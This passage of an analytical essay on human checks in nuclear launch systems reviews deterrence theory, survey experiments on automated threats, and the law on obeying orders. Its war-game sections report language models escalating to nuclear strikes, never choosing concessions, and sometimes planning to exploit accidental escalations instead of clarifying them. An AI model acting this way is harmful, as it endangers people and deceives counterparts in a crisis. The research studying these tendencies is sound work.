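Averages are also a poor guide to what a single person would do. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* cites research in which people who supported punitive policies at home, such as the death penalty for murder, were more willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy. A country has one president at a time, who may be much more or much less willing to use them than the average person.

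The experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often people will fail. If a separate source of information helps students, cadets and online volunteers, it will probably help officers too. But the fact that cadets followed bad advice about aircraft 8% of the time is no good reason to expect officers to follow a false missile warning at the same rate.

### Five models at war in 2024

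A human check would matter less if language models held back on their own. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first systematic tests of whether they do. Eight simulated nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

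Each day, the model running a nation wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It could also send messages. Another model summarised the consequences for the next day. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. The researchers told the models their actions would have real-world consequences but didn't tell them they were in a simulation.

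All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. The escalations were often sudden and hard to predict. Some of the models' written reasoning cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first to justify violence.

Rivera and colleagues cite 2021 work by John Emery in which war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suggested that people show more empathy when a realistic game makes them feel the weight of their decisions. If so, a system that presents an attack as options on a screen could make its human users less restrained, even without a language model.

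All five models are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues also cautioned that their prompts had probably affected the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) supports this caution, since its two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's war game substantially reduced escalation. Operators could use such changes to restrain a model, but their choices could also make the same model more aggressive.

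### Frontier models in 2026

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer test with newer models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In a tournament of 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

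The models rarely held back. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, all but one. That count is probably a little high, because it includes every action above a certain level on his scale, and two of those actions are only threats to attack cities. Still, the models treated limited nuclear strikes as an ordinary tool. No model chose any of the eight concessions or withdrawals on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of the choices.

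All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game made its actions more extreme. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts his explanation in the main text.) Claude never reached all-out war, although it threatened strategic strikes in 64% of its games.

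GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline, so a tester who had seen only games without one might have judged it safe. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its highest moves was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. At 175, a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one.

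The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two, so the games don't establish that time pressure makes models dangerous, as it may do with people. Running the same story with and without a deadline would be a better test.

Payne's procedure also included something like a second-thought step, in which a model had to assess its own judgement before acting and explain how its choice fitted its forecast. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Payne didn't test whether the models would have been even more aggressive without this step. But it gave them no new information and nobody to disagree with them. It seems to have achieved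 little, so asking a model to reconsider is a poor substitute for a separate check.

The accidents came closest to testing how models cope with misunderstanding. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, and at least one happened in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and because the rules allowed public statements, it could have told its opponent that the escalation was a mistake. Instead, models sometimes planned to exploit the accident, for instance by letting the opponent think they were reckless, which in a real crisis would lose one of the best chances to stop a war.

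### Experts in the same scenario

These games don't show whether people would have behaved better. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, and to language models simulating such teams. The human and machine responses were considerably alike overall but differed on individual actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

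When Lamparth and colleagues had a model simulate a debate among the team's members, the debate was shallow and implausibly harmonious. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions. Several copies of one model might therefore look like a panel of advisers but hardly disagree. This matters for a second-thought step because Milgram's results suggest that disagreement makes refusal easier.

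Even this comparison comes from a game. The experts knew that no real city would be destroyed, and the models are now several generations old. The study supports the view that language models are poor stand-ins for expert teams, but it doesn't show how either would behave with real weapons.

### How a game shapes the answer

The scoring in Payne's game favoured aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game regardless of how many people died. Threats of strategic nuclear attack gained their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules could reward the first side to do so. The models didn't have the numerical values of the actions, but they could track changes in territory and whether they were losing. Payne takes GPT-5.2's defeats as evidence that rivals exploit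 restraint, but the rules themselves would have made a restrained player lose territory to any more aggressive opponent.

The prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the model read that its opponent might launch a massive nuclear strike within hours, that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and that success required decisive nuclear action. This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, so it was doing what its instructions recommended. The instructions for another scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo but then required the model to consider all options. These instructions make Payne's finding that the taboo hardly restrained the models less surprising.

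Payne answers part of this criticism by pointing out that the three models behaved differently under the same instructions. This shows that the models have tendencies of their own, but not how strong those tendencies would be under other instructions, and Payne emphasises how much the framing mattered. He also suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human preferences, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

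None of the 30 actions in Payne's game let a model check whether the intelligence about an attack was true. A model could escalate, hold its position or back down, but it could not ask for a radar reading or wait for a second source. The game therefore tested what a model would do when it had to accept the premises of a crisis, whereas a second-thought step exists largely to question them.

A deployed launch system would differ from a chatbot in a game. Its developers might train it on military data, limit it to a few outputs and surround it with ordinary software that blocked certain actions. Someone would also write its instructions, perhaps with great care or in the middle of a war. Different instructions could change the result of a game, so a peaceful result would be no more reliable than a violent one.

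A more informative test would give a model an ambiguous missile warning, with sensor readings that sometimes disagreed, and let it launch, wait, request more data or refer the decision to a person. The researchers would include both false alarms and simulated real attacks, and count the mistakes in each. They would vary the deadline and the wording of the order separately, keeping the rest of the scenario the same. They would need to invent new kinds of false alarm, since a model may recognise the historical ones. Officers could take the same test, with and without the model's advice.

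## Whether removing the human makes a threat more believable

The strongest strategic argument against a second-thought step is that an enemy could plan around the pause, making war more likely even if the system paused and checked reliably. An attacker who expects the other side's leader to hesitate may gamble that the hesitation will last, but no attacker can expect a machine to hesitate out of fear.

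In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling worried that an adversary might not believe a nuclear threat if the country making it could still reconsider. Some threats are easy to believe, he observes in *The Art of Commitment*. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had carefully checked whether it was the right policy. A threat to start a nuclear war over another country's territory is much harder to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Schelling thought the Soviets would naturally expect the Americans to "think it over once more". His remedy was for the country to put itself in a position where it could not help responding, like an army that burns the bridge behind it.

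### Chicken and the roulette wheel

The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window should win if the other driver sees it, believes it and can still turn, but the cars will crash if both drivers throw out their wheels.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 point, swerving alone costs 1, and a crash costs 100. If p is the chance that the other driver won't swerve, driving straight on is better only if

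(1 − p) − 100p > −p

which means that p must be below 1%. A driver who faces even a 2% chance of meeting someone who can't or won't turn should therefore swerve. The numbers are invented, but they show that a threat of disaster can work without being anywhere near certain.

*Threat That Leaves Something to Chance* (Schelling, 1980), a chapter first published in 1960, describes a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a small, known probability of setting off total war each time. The box's owner tells the Russians that it will keep running until they meet his demands, and shows them that he can't stop it. They can then believe the threat without believing that he would choose to destroy both countries. Schelling adds in a footnote that a more automatic box may be less risky, because the enemy has less reason to prolong the danger to see whether the owner will back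 down.

Schelling's box is weaker support for automation than it seems, because it does not always fire when the enemy crosses a line. He wanted the daily risk to be small, partly because the enemy might have misjudged the situation or lost control of its own forces. If a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both survive, whereas a machine that always fires would start the war.

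Schelling also thought that governments run by people already leave a good deal to chance. A decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, whether a message is wrong, or whether somebody panics. In October 1962 President Kennedy said that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling considered this threat probably inconsistent with Kennedy's policy of matching the response to the provocation, but not entirely incredible. He argued that one missile might still have triggered all-out war even if Kennedy had promised moderation. An enemy therefore can't safely count on hesitation. A second-thought step makes a launch less likely, but it can't reduce the chance to zero, and in the game of chicken a 1% chance was enough.

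### Three surveys about Estonia

Experiments can partly answer whether automation makes a threat that people already half believe much more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with members of the British public and members of parliament (MPs).

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed that Putin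 gave the order. In the automated version, the system is also switched on.

The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
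|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Up | No significant change | Up |
| Perceived chance of an accident | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The first survey found strong evidence that automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use (p < .001) and weaker evidence that it affected willingness to back down (p < .05). When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when the decision was Putin's, but between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. They found no significant difference on any of these, perhaps because either kind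 of nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

The wording may have contributed to these results. The automated version included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers cut that sentence from the second survey, along with the matching one about Putin, because a real system might have an override. People still found the automated threat more believable. The effect on their willingness to back down pointed the same way as before but was no longer statistically significant.

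The researchers kept the softer wording for the MPs and showed each of them both versions in random order, which gets more information from a small sample. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated (p ≈ .02), a net change of roughly ten people in a sample of 117. But *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the machine in control, and the chance of an accident at 26.3% and 28.2%. Both pairs of estimates are too close to tell apart.

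In theory, a more believable threat makes the target more likely to back down. In the second public survey, automation made the threat more believable but had no clear effect on willingness to back down. MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they didn't find it more believable. Even in the first survey, belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to back down.

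Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for backing down. The first explanation works only if the MPs disliked not knowing the odds, as many people do, because someone who puts the chance of nuclear use at 39% for both kinds of threat faces the same expected loss from both.

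The result could also be partly due to chance. The MPs answered three main questions, and a common correction for asking three would require a p-value below about .017. The p-value for this result seems to be slightly above that. The MPs also saw both versions, so they might have guessed what the researchers were testing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that this rarely changes answers much.

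### What backing down would achieve

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might help the country making the threat, because the target will want to escape the danger. But backing down helps the target only if it reduces that danger.

In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. Automation therefore did not increase the risk that Britain could avoid by backing down. The MPs' average answers imply that backing down would cut the chance of nuclear use by about 12 points with Putin in control and about 11 with the machine in control. If people were only comparing risks, automation should not have made them more willing to back down.

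The participants may have assumed that Putin would switch the system off once he had Estonia, so that backing down would soon end the danger of an accident. Schelling's black box works this way, since it stops when the enemy complies. But nothing in the scenario guaranteed that Putin would switch the system off, and a leader who had just seen it work might prefer to leave it on. The participants may also have reacted to the idea of a machine in charge of nuclear weapons without comparing the risks.

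The MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike near 40%, and many still wanted to defend Estonia. They may have valued the alliance very highly, or taken a percentage in a survey less seriously than they would in a cabinet meeting. Either way, disbelief was not the main reason for refusing to give in, so making the threat more believable could have only a limited effect.

Russia could also get much of the effect without a machine. Participants first read a version in which Putin warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first survey, support for crossing the line fell from 54% after this vague warning to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Among the MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz found that making the threat explicit shifted the average answer by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added 0.18. The order may have affected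 the comparison, since everyone read the vague warning first. Still, the MPs' answers suggest that a leader who keeps control of the weapons can get about two-thirds of the effect by making an explicit threat.

### Bluffing about automation

The participants could take it for granted that the automated system existed, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe it did. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) admit in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this is a serious problem. Leaders don't like giving up control of important decisions, so a claim to have done so is suspicious. No state would let an enemy inspect its launch software, since that might reveal a weakness. And if automation does help a state coerce others, states have a reason to claim falsely that they have it.

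In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the diplomat Averell Harriman that if the Americans sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles at the time that could reach Washington. Schelling accepted that such performances can frighten people, but he did not want the United States to base its own deterrence on one.

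Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could make a claim of automation easier to believe. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A dictator who distrusts his officers, or a leader who is losing a war, might actually take the risk of automating. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm the claim. They also argue that the claim doesn't have to be fully believed to work, because even a modest chance that it is true may frighten the other side. That is reasonable, but their surveys can't support it, since every participant who read about the machine was also told that intelligence had confirmed it. If the effect shrinks in proportion to doubt, a target that gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about six points instead of twelve.

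A working demonstration could show that a machine is able to launch missiles, but not that it is switched on today or that nobody has kept a way to stop it. A leader is in the best position when the enemy believes there is no override but a secret one exists. The enemy can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt any claim that there is no override.

This weakens the case for actually removing the second-thought step. From outside, an automated launcher and a convincing fake look the same, so giving up the override gains credibility only if the enemy has good enough intelligence to tell them apart. If it doesn't, the state takes on the full danger of the machine for a benefit it would have gained by lying. A useful follow-up experiment would vary how confident the intelligence agencies are, and add a version in which Putin openly keeps a person who can cancel the launch, which might frighten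 people nearly as much.

### Why Schwartz and Horowitz still oppose it

Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes they found, of 9 to 13 percentage points, meaningful but modest, and they say NATO countries should not automate their own launch decisions. They think an automated system might malfunction or be hacked, that people might trust it too much, and that it might escalate a crisis before anyone could correct it. They cite VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike, as an example of a computer making its owners' fears worse. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression, and the program contributed to the war scare of 1983.

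Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automated launcher would be an even more tempting target for an enemy to hack.

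The threat could also fail. If NATO crosses the line and Putin was bluffing, he loses face. If the automated system is real, it fires, and Russia may face nuclear retaliation over Estonia. In the first survey, more than 40% of the public supported crossing the line even after reading that the system was on. A leader who switched it on would be risking his country on the assumption that NATO's leaders did not share that view.

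Schwartz and Horowitz still expect some governments to be tempted to automate. A state might do so because it fears decapitation, because AI has made conventional war so fast that it fears sudden defeat, or because it is already losing. They want NATO to practise its response in war games and to consider announcing in advance that it will sanction any state that builds such a system. For nuclear-armed states, they think the surest protection is a force that can survive a first strike.

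If a country's nuclear force can survive a first strike, a leader's hesitation only postpones retaliation. An attacker would have to bet that the survivors would never retaliate, even a week later, and even a small chance of being wrong should be enough to deter the attack. The argument that removing the human makes the threat more believable is therefore weaker for the United States than Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand implies. It is stronger for a state with a small force that an enemy might destroy while its leader hesitated.

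Submarines that are safe from attack are less useful against another country's automatic launch system. Britain already has such submarines, and the surveys still found some willingness to give in, because the threat of retaliation can't stop a computer programmed to fire. The submarines also do little to make a promise to start a nuclear war for an ally more believable. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. An automatic system could make that promise more believable, but it would also commit the United States to sacrificing New York even if the attack on Paris turned out to be a false alarm.

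## The "good German" argument about machines that follow orders

One moral argument for keeping humans in nuclear launch systems compares a machine that launches on command with the "good German". The phrase is an ironic name for a German who went along with Nazi rule and later said he had only obeyed orders, a plea lawyers call the superior-orders defence. Deterrence theorists, however, see a person who might hesitate as a weakness that an enemy can exploit.

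People who make the comparison often mix two arguments. The first compares the machine to the obedient German because it will carry out any order, so automation removes the last person who might refuse. The second compares the official in charge to the German, because he blames the machine as he would once have blamed his superiors. Both arguments rely on what courts have decided about obedience.

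### What courts decided about orders

Before the Nuremberg trial began, the Allies agreed in Article 8 of the tribunal's charter that acting on orders would not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce his punishment because of it. Most of the defendants pleaded Hitler's orders anyway. The judges rejected the plea and added their own test, which was "not the existence of the order, but whether moral choice was in fact possible".

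The International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950) turned the test into a rule. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on a government's or superior's order remains responsible, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The international judge Cassese notes in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law* that the UN General Assembly never formally adopted this wording, but he says most lawyers now regard the principles as binding custom.

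People still disagree about how little choice a person can have and still be responsible for obeying an order. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in the shootings at Srebrenica in 1995 and said he would have been shot if he had refused. A narrow majority of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that such a threat could reduce a soldier's sentence for killing innocent people but could not excuse him. Ceccaroni (2026) calls this a more rigorous approach to orders under duress.

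The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, is more lenient about orders. Under Article 33, whose text appears in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, an order excuses a person only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person was "under a legal obligation to obey orders" of that government or superior.
2. The person "did not know that the order was unlawful".
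3. The order "was not manifestly unlawful".

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders is mainly useful against a charge of war crimes. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German foreign office, calls the article an uneasy compromise. Some states wanted no such defence, while others, chiefly the United States, worried about soldiers who have to obey quickly and can't judge an order's legality in the middle of a war.

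A launch order fits these conditions badly. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann described manifest unlawfulness as flying "like a black flag above the order given". But an order to retaliate against a real attack and one based on a false alarm reach the crew in the same form. The law on the weapons themselves is also unsettled. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide about extreme self-defence when a state's survival was at stake. A crew that fired because of a false alarm would therefore have a fair chance of meeting all three conditions. (It would probably never have to try, since neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the court.)

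### Eichmann's plea

Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. At the end of his trial in 1961, he said only the political leaders were guilty. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* gives his words to the court as "I accuse the leaders of abusing my obedience." The next year he wrote to Israel's president asking for mercy. According to DW, he distinguished the leaders from people like him, "forced to serve as mere instruments in the hands of the leaders".

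The court rejected Eichmann's plea and convicted him on all 15 counts (International Crimes Database, *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*), and Israel hanged him.

Eichmann's account of himself was also untrue. The political scientist Lippman writes that Eichmann presented himself as a transport expert following orders, while the historical record shows that he had primary authority over matters concerning the "Final Solution". He is therefore a poor model for a machine that only obeys, and a much better one for an official who helps to run a system and then claims that it controlled him.

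### Wiener's two portraits

*God and Golem, Inc.* came out three years after the trial and contains both arguments, a page apart. Wiener describes a type of engineer or manager he calls the gadget worshiper, who is impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable. The gadget worshiper chooses meek subordinates who put themselves wholly at his disposal. He is delighted to learn that a machine could do some of their work, because it would be an efficient, swift subordinate, "never talking back". If he has something immoral in mind, the machine will not reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance".

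Wiener thought people like machines partly because they want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision. They can place it on chance, on superiors whose policies they may not question, or on a device they can't fully understand but presume to be objective. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first. A firing squad gets some blank cartridges among the live ones, so each man can believe he fired a blank. Wiener wrote that Eichmann's defence rested on the same desire, and that the official who pushes the button in the next, and last, atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case.

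The two portraits are less compatible than they seem. If a machine does exactly what its owner tells it, the owner has nobody else to blame. It can serve as an excuse only if it appears to judge for itself. A radio link that fires missiles on the president's word is a perfect subordinate, but it gives the president no excuse. A program that calculates a 99.9% chance that an attack is under way provides an excellent excuse, though it fires nothing. A fully automatic launcher would be both subordinate and excuse, because it would judge the warning and carry out the order.

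### The machine as perfect subordinate

Written out, the argument about obedience has three premises:

1. Some launch orders will be mistaken or criminal.
2. People who receive such an order sometimes refuse it, and a machine built to carry out every authentic order never does.
3. For some of these orders, a refusal is the only thing left that could prevent the launch.

Therefore, replacing those people with a machine makes some wrongful launches more likely.

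The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is weaker than people who use the analogy tend to assume. None of the well-known false alarms involved someone who believed in the attack and still declined to answer it, and most of Milgram's participants kept obeying. In the best American example, officials prepared for a bad order rather than refusing one. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary in 1974, later said that in President Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order. If his account is right, he was asking for a check that an automatic system would have made only if somebody had programmed it to.

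The third premise depends on the design, since one American missile crew can't keep its squadron's missiles on the ground by refusing.

The argument also does not establish what a state should do. It shows that automation has a drawback. To show that the people should stay, it would need the further premise that this drawback outweighs the harm done when people wrongly refuse lawful orders.

### The machine as an excuse

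The argument about blame runs differently:

1. People are less willing to do something terrible if they feel that they will have to answer for it.
2. An automated launch system lets the leader, the officers and the engineers each feel that something else made the decision.

Therefore, they will be more willing to build such a system, to switch it on or to follow its advice.

The philosopher Günther Anders described the second premise in 1956, before Eichmann's trial. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz translates a passage in which Anders calls decision-making computers "electronic conscience automatons" that take on the responsibility while the human being stands aside and washes his hands, relieved and triumphant. Anders thought people felt ashamed beside their own products, which they can repair and improve in ways they can't improve themselves. He also objected that a computer can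 weigh only what someone has turned into figures, so the destruction of a country enters the calculation as a loss to set against a gain. The resulting number seems more objective than an officer's horror at the idea, though it leaves more out.

Schwarz adds that people who defer to such systems lose the habit of moral judgement. If she is right, an officer who has approved a machine's recommendations for years may no longer be much of a check on it when it is wrong. Her claim is plausible and could be tested, but the experiments on automation bias measured only single sessions, so they don't show whether judgement declines over a career.

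Some direct evidence suggests that people who know launch systems want to be relieved of the decision. Imbrie and Buchanan's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* quotes a former Soviet colonel who praised Perimeter because it took a unique responsibility away from senior politicians and the military. His remark strongly supports Wiener's argument, but it can also be read more kindly, in a way close to Yarynich's view that switching the system on could help a leader wait. Relief from responsibility is dangerous when it makes launching easier, but in this case it could have made launching less urgent.

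Roger Fisher, an American negotiation expert, went in the opposite direction. He proposed implanting a capsule containing the nuclear codes near the heart of an officer who would always accompany the president and carry a large butcher's knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill that officer. Fisher's friends at the Pentagon were appalled, and one objected that the president "might never push the button". In raising this objection, the friend accepted the first premise of the argument about blame. The objection also points to a weakness in Fisher's remedy, because an enemy who knew about the knife might doubt that any retaliation would come.

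Anders thought Claude Eatherly was a real example of someone who refused the excuse. Eatherly commanded the aircraft that checked the weather over Hiroshima and signalled that the bomber could go ahead. He later said that guilt tormented him, and he wrote to Anders from a psychiatric hospital. Anders described him as Eichmann's opposite, a man who "recognizes machinery as the fatal danger to conscience". According to Taratko, Anders made the comparison in a letter prompted by Eichmann's capture.

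Eatherly is a doubtful example, however. The Spectator (1962) was already treating his story as a legend that others had found useful. Even in Anders's account, Eatherly had second thoughts after the city had burned. His case shows that a person can accept blame for a small part in a large operation, but it doesn't show that accepting blame would have stopped him from taking part.

The excuse of following a machine's orders is weaker in law than it feels. A computer is neither a government nor a superior, so an officer who acted on its warning could not plead its orders under Article 33. If a leader had told him to follow the computer, the order would be the leader's. He would have a better defense in mistake, if he believed missiles were coming because the system reported them. *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that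 coerce him, and accepts an order as an excuse only in limited ways, such as when it led the subordinate into a mistake. A warning computer guides an officer without threatening him. A court might well have to acquit an officer who sincerely trusted it.

The machine can ease an official's conscience, but fear of a court probably matters little here. Nuremberg needed judges, prisons and a winning side, and an official who expects a nuclear war may not expect any of them to be left.

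### Whether a machine can be guilty

A common objection is that the comparison makes no sense because a machine is not a moral agent. We blame the good German because he could have refused, which a machine can no more do than a bullet can. The Nuremberg judges said that crimes are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and their test was whether the accused had a moral choice, so a launch computer could never be guilty.

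This is correct, but it weakens the argument very little, because neither version requires the machine to be guilty. The argument about obedience is that refusal is no longer possible, while the one about blame concerns the guilt of people.

The objection even supports keeping people in the launch process. The law punishes subordinates for obeying unlawful orders partly so that others will think before they obey. The threat of trial can restrain a soldier but not software, so a state that automates the last steps also gives up whatever restraint that threat had provided there.

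### Who answers for an automatic launch

If the machine can't be guilty, the guilt has to fall on the people who designed it, ordered it and switched it on. Some defenders of automation could welcome this. A human launch chain involves hundreds of people, each of whom can blame somebody else. In an American missile squadron, where two launch commands are enough, every crew can tell itself that the others would have fired anyway, much as each member of a firing squad can believe he had the blank cartridge. An automatic system would leave a signed order to activate it and a record of who approved its rules, so responsibility might be clearer than it is now.

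The law mostly supports them. Under Nuremberg Principle III, heads of state have no immunity for international crimes. Cassese finds it surprising that the 1950 principles mention complicity but not planning, ordering or a commander's failure to act, though later statutes cover all three. A Nuremberg transcript published by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project includes the argument, made about members of the SS, that a man who sails under the skull and crossbones "cannot say that he never expected to fire a cannon". Similarly, a leader who activated an automated launcher could not easily claim surprise when it launched.

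Engineers might be even more exposed. The International Criminal Court first dealt with Article 33 in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that ruled Timbuktu. It held that the defence covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who assist or contribute. On that reading, an engineer charged with assisting an unlawful launch could not plead that the ministry had ordered the software. Langmack thinks the court misread its statute, and points out that someone organising support from far away may find it harder than a soldier on the spot to tell whether an order is legal. The same is true of a programmer who writes a message-routing module ten years before anyone uses it.

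Anders sensibly held that people who create monstrous machines are guilty, because they act consciously and could refuse. He did not count Eichmann among the millions of workers whose specialised jobs kept them from picturing the final result.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns its behaviour. Its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

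For nuclear launch, the gap in responsibility is narrower than it sounds. Connecting a system that makes unpredictable errors to weapons that can't be recalled is an ordinary human decision, and a person can be at fault for it without having predicted the particular error.

The better reply to the objection is that clear responsibility prevents a launch only if somebody feels it beforehand. Even a perfect record of who signed the activation order would not undo the damage. A leader who signs that order for a war that may never come may feel much less responsible than one who has to choose targets.

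### Crews who already obey

The strongest objection is that the people in the chain are already trained to behave like machines. The usual evidence is the case of Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In 1973, while training to become a missile launch officer, he asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. Although he had not refused an order, the Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him for failing to show acceptable leadership. It held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did need to know because he was a human being.

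The Air Force had a reason for removing Hering. If every officer investigated the president's state of mind, no enemy could be sure that a valid order would produce a launch, and officers would be putting their own judgement above an elected leader's. But nobody else in the chain was responsible for answering Hering's question either. Removing him also showed the other trainees that they could lose their positions for asking it.

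Petrov saw the same habits on the Soviet side. He said his colleagues were professional soldiers, "taught to give and obey orders", while he was the only officer at his post with a civilian education. He believed most of them would have reported the alarm as real.

Training can affect what people want as well as what they do. In *On tickling the dragon's tail*, Gilinsky (2016) recalls a talk he heard half a century earlier by an American general who had led bombers towards the Soviet Union during the Cuban crisis, believing that he was on his way to attack it. The general said that turning back had been the most disappointing moment of his life. This shook Gilinsky, who had found him kind and thoughtful and had expected him to describe his relief. The film *Fail Safe* shows a more extreme case, in which bomber pilots under orders to ignore any recall fly on while members of their own families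 plead with them over the radio. *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* describes these obedient soldiers as an extension of the faulty machine.

So a person in the chain may add almost nothing. This defeats the claim that any person is better than a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine would be as good. Training makes refusal rarer but not impossible, and an air force can partly undo that training. For example, it could teach crews what a false alarm looks like and stop discharging people for asking about one. Vallini treats what he calls instinctive obedience as the basis of a separate defence. If the law excuses a soldier because he obeyed by reflex, the officials who drilled that reflex into him bear more of the responsibility.

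### Machines that refuse

Engineers could also build a machine that refuses some orders. Coded locks already do this, and a launcher that required confirmation from two kinds of sensor would not have fired in most of the famous false alarms. A language model might go further and object to an order that nobody had thought to forbid.

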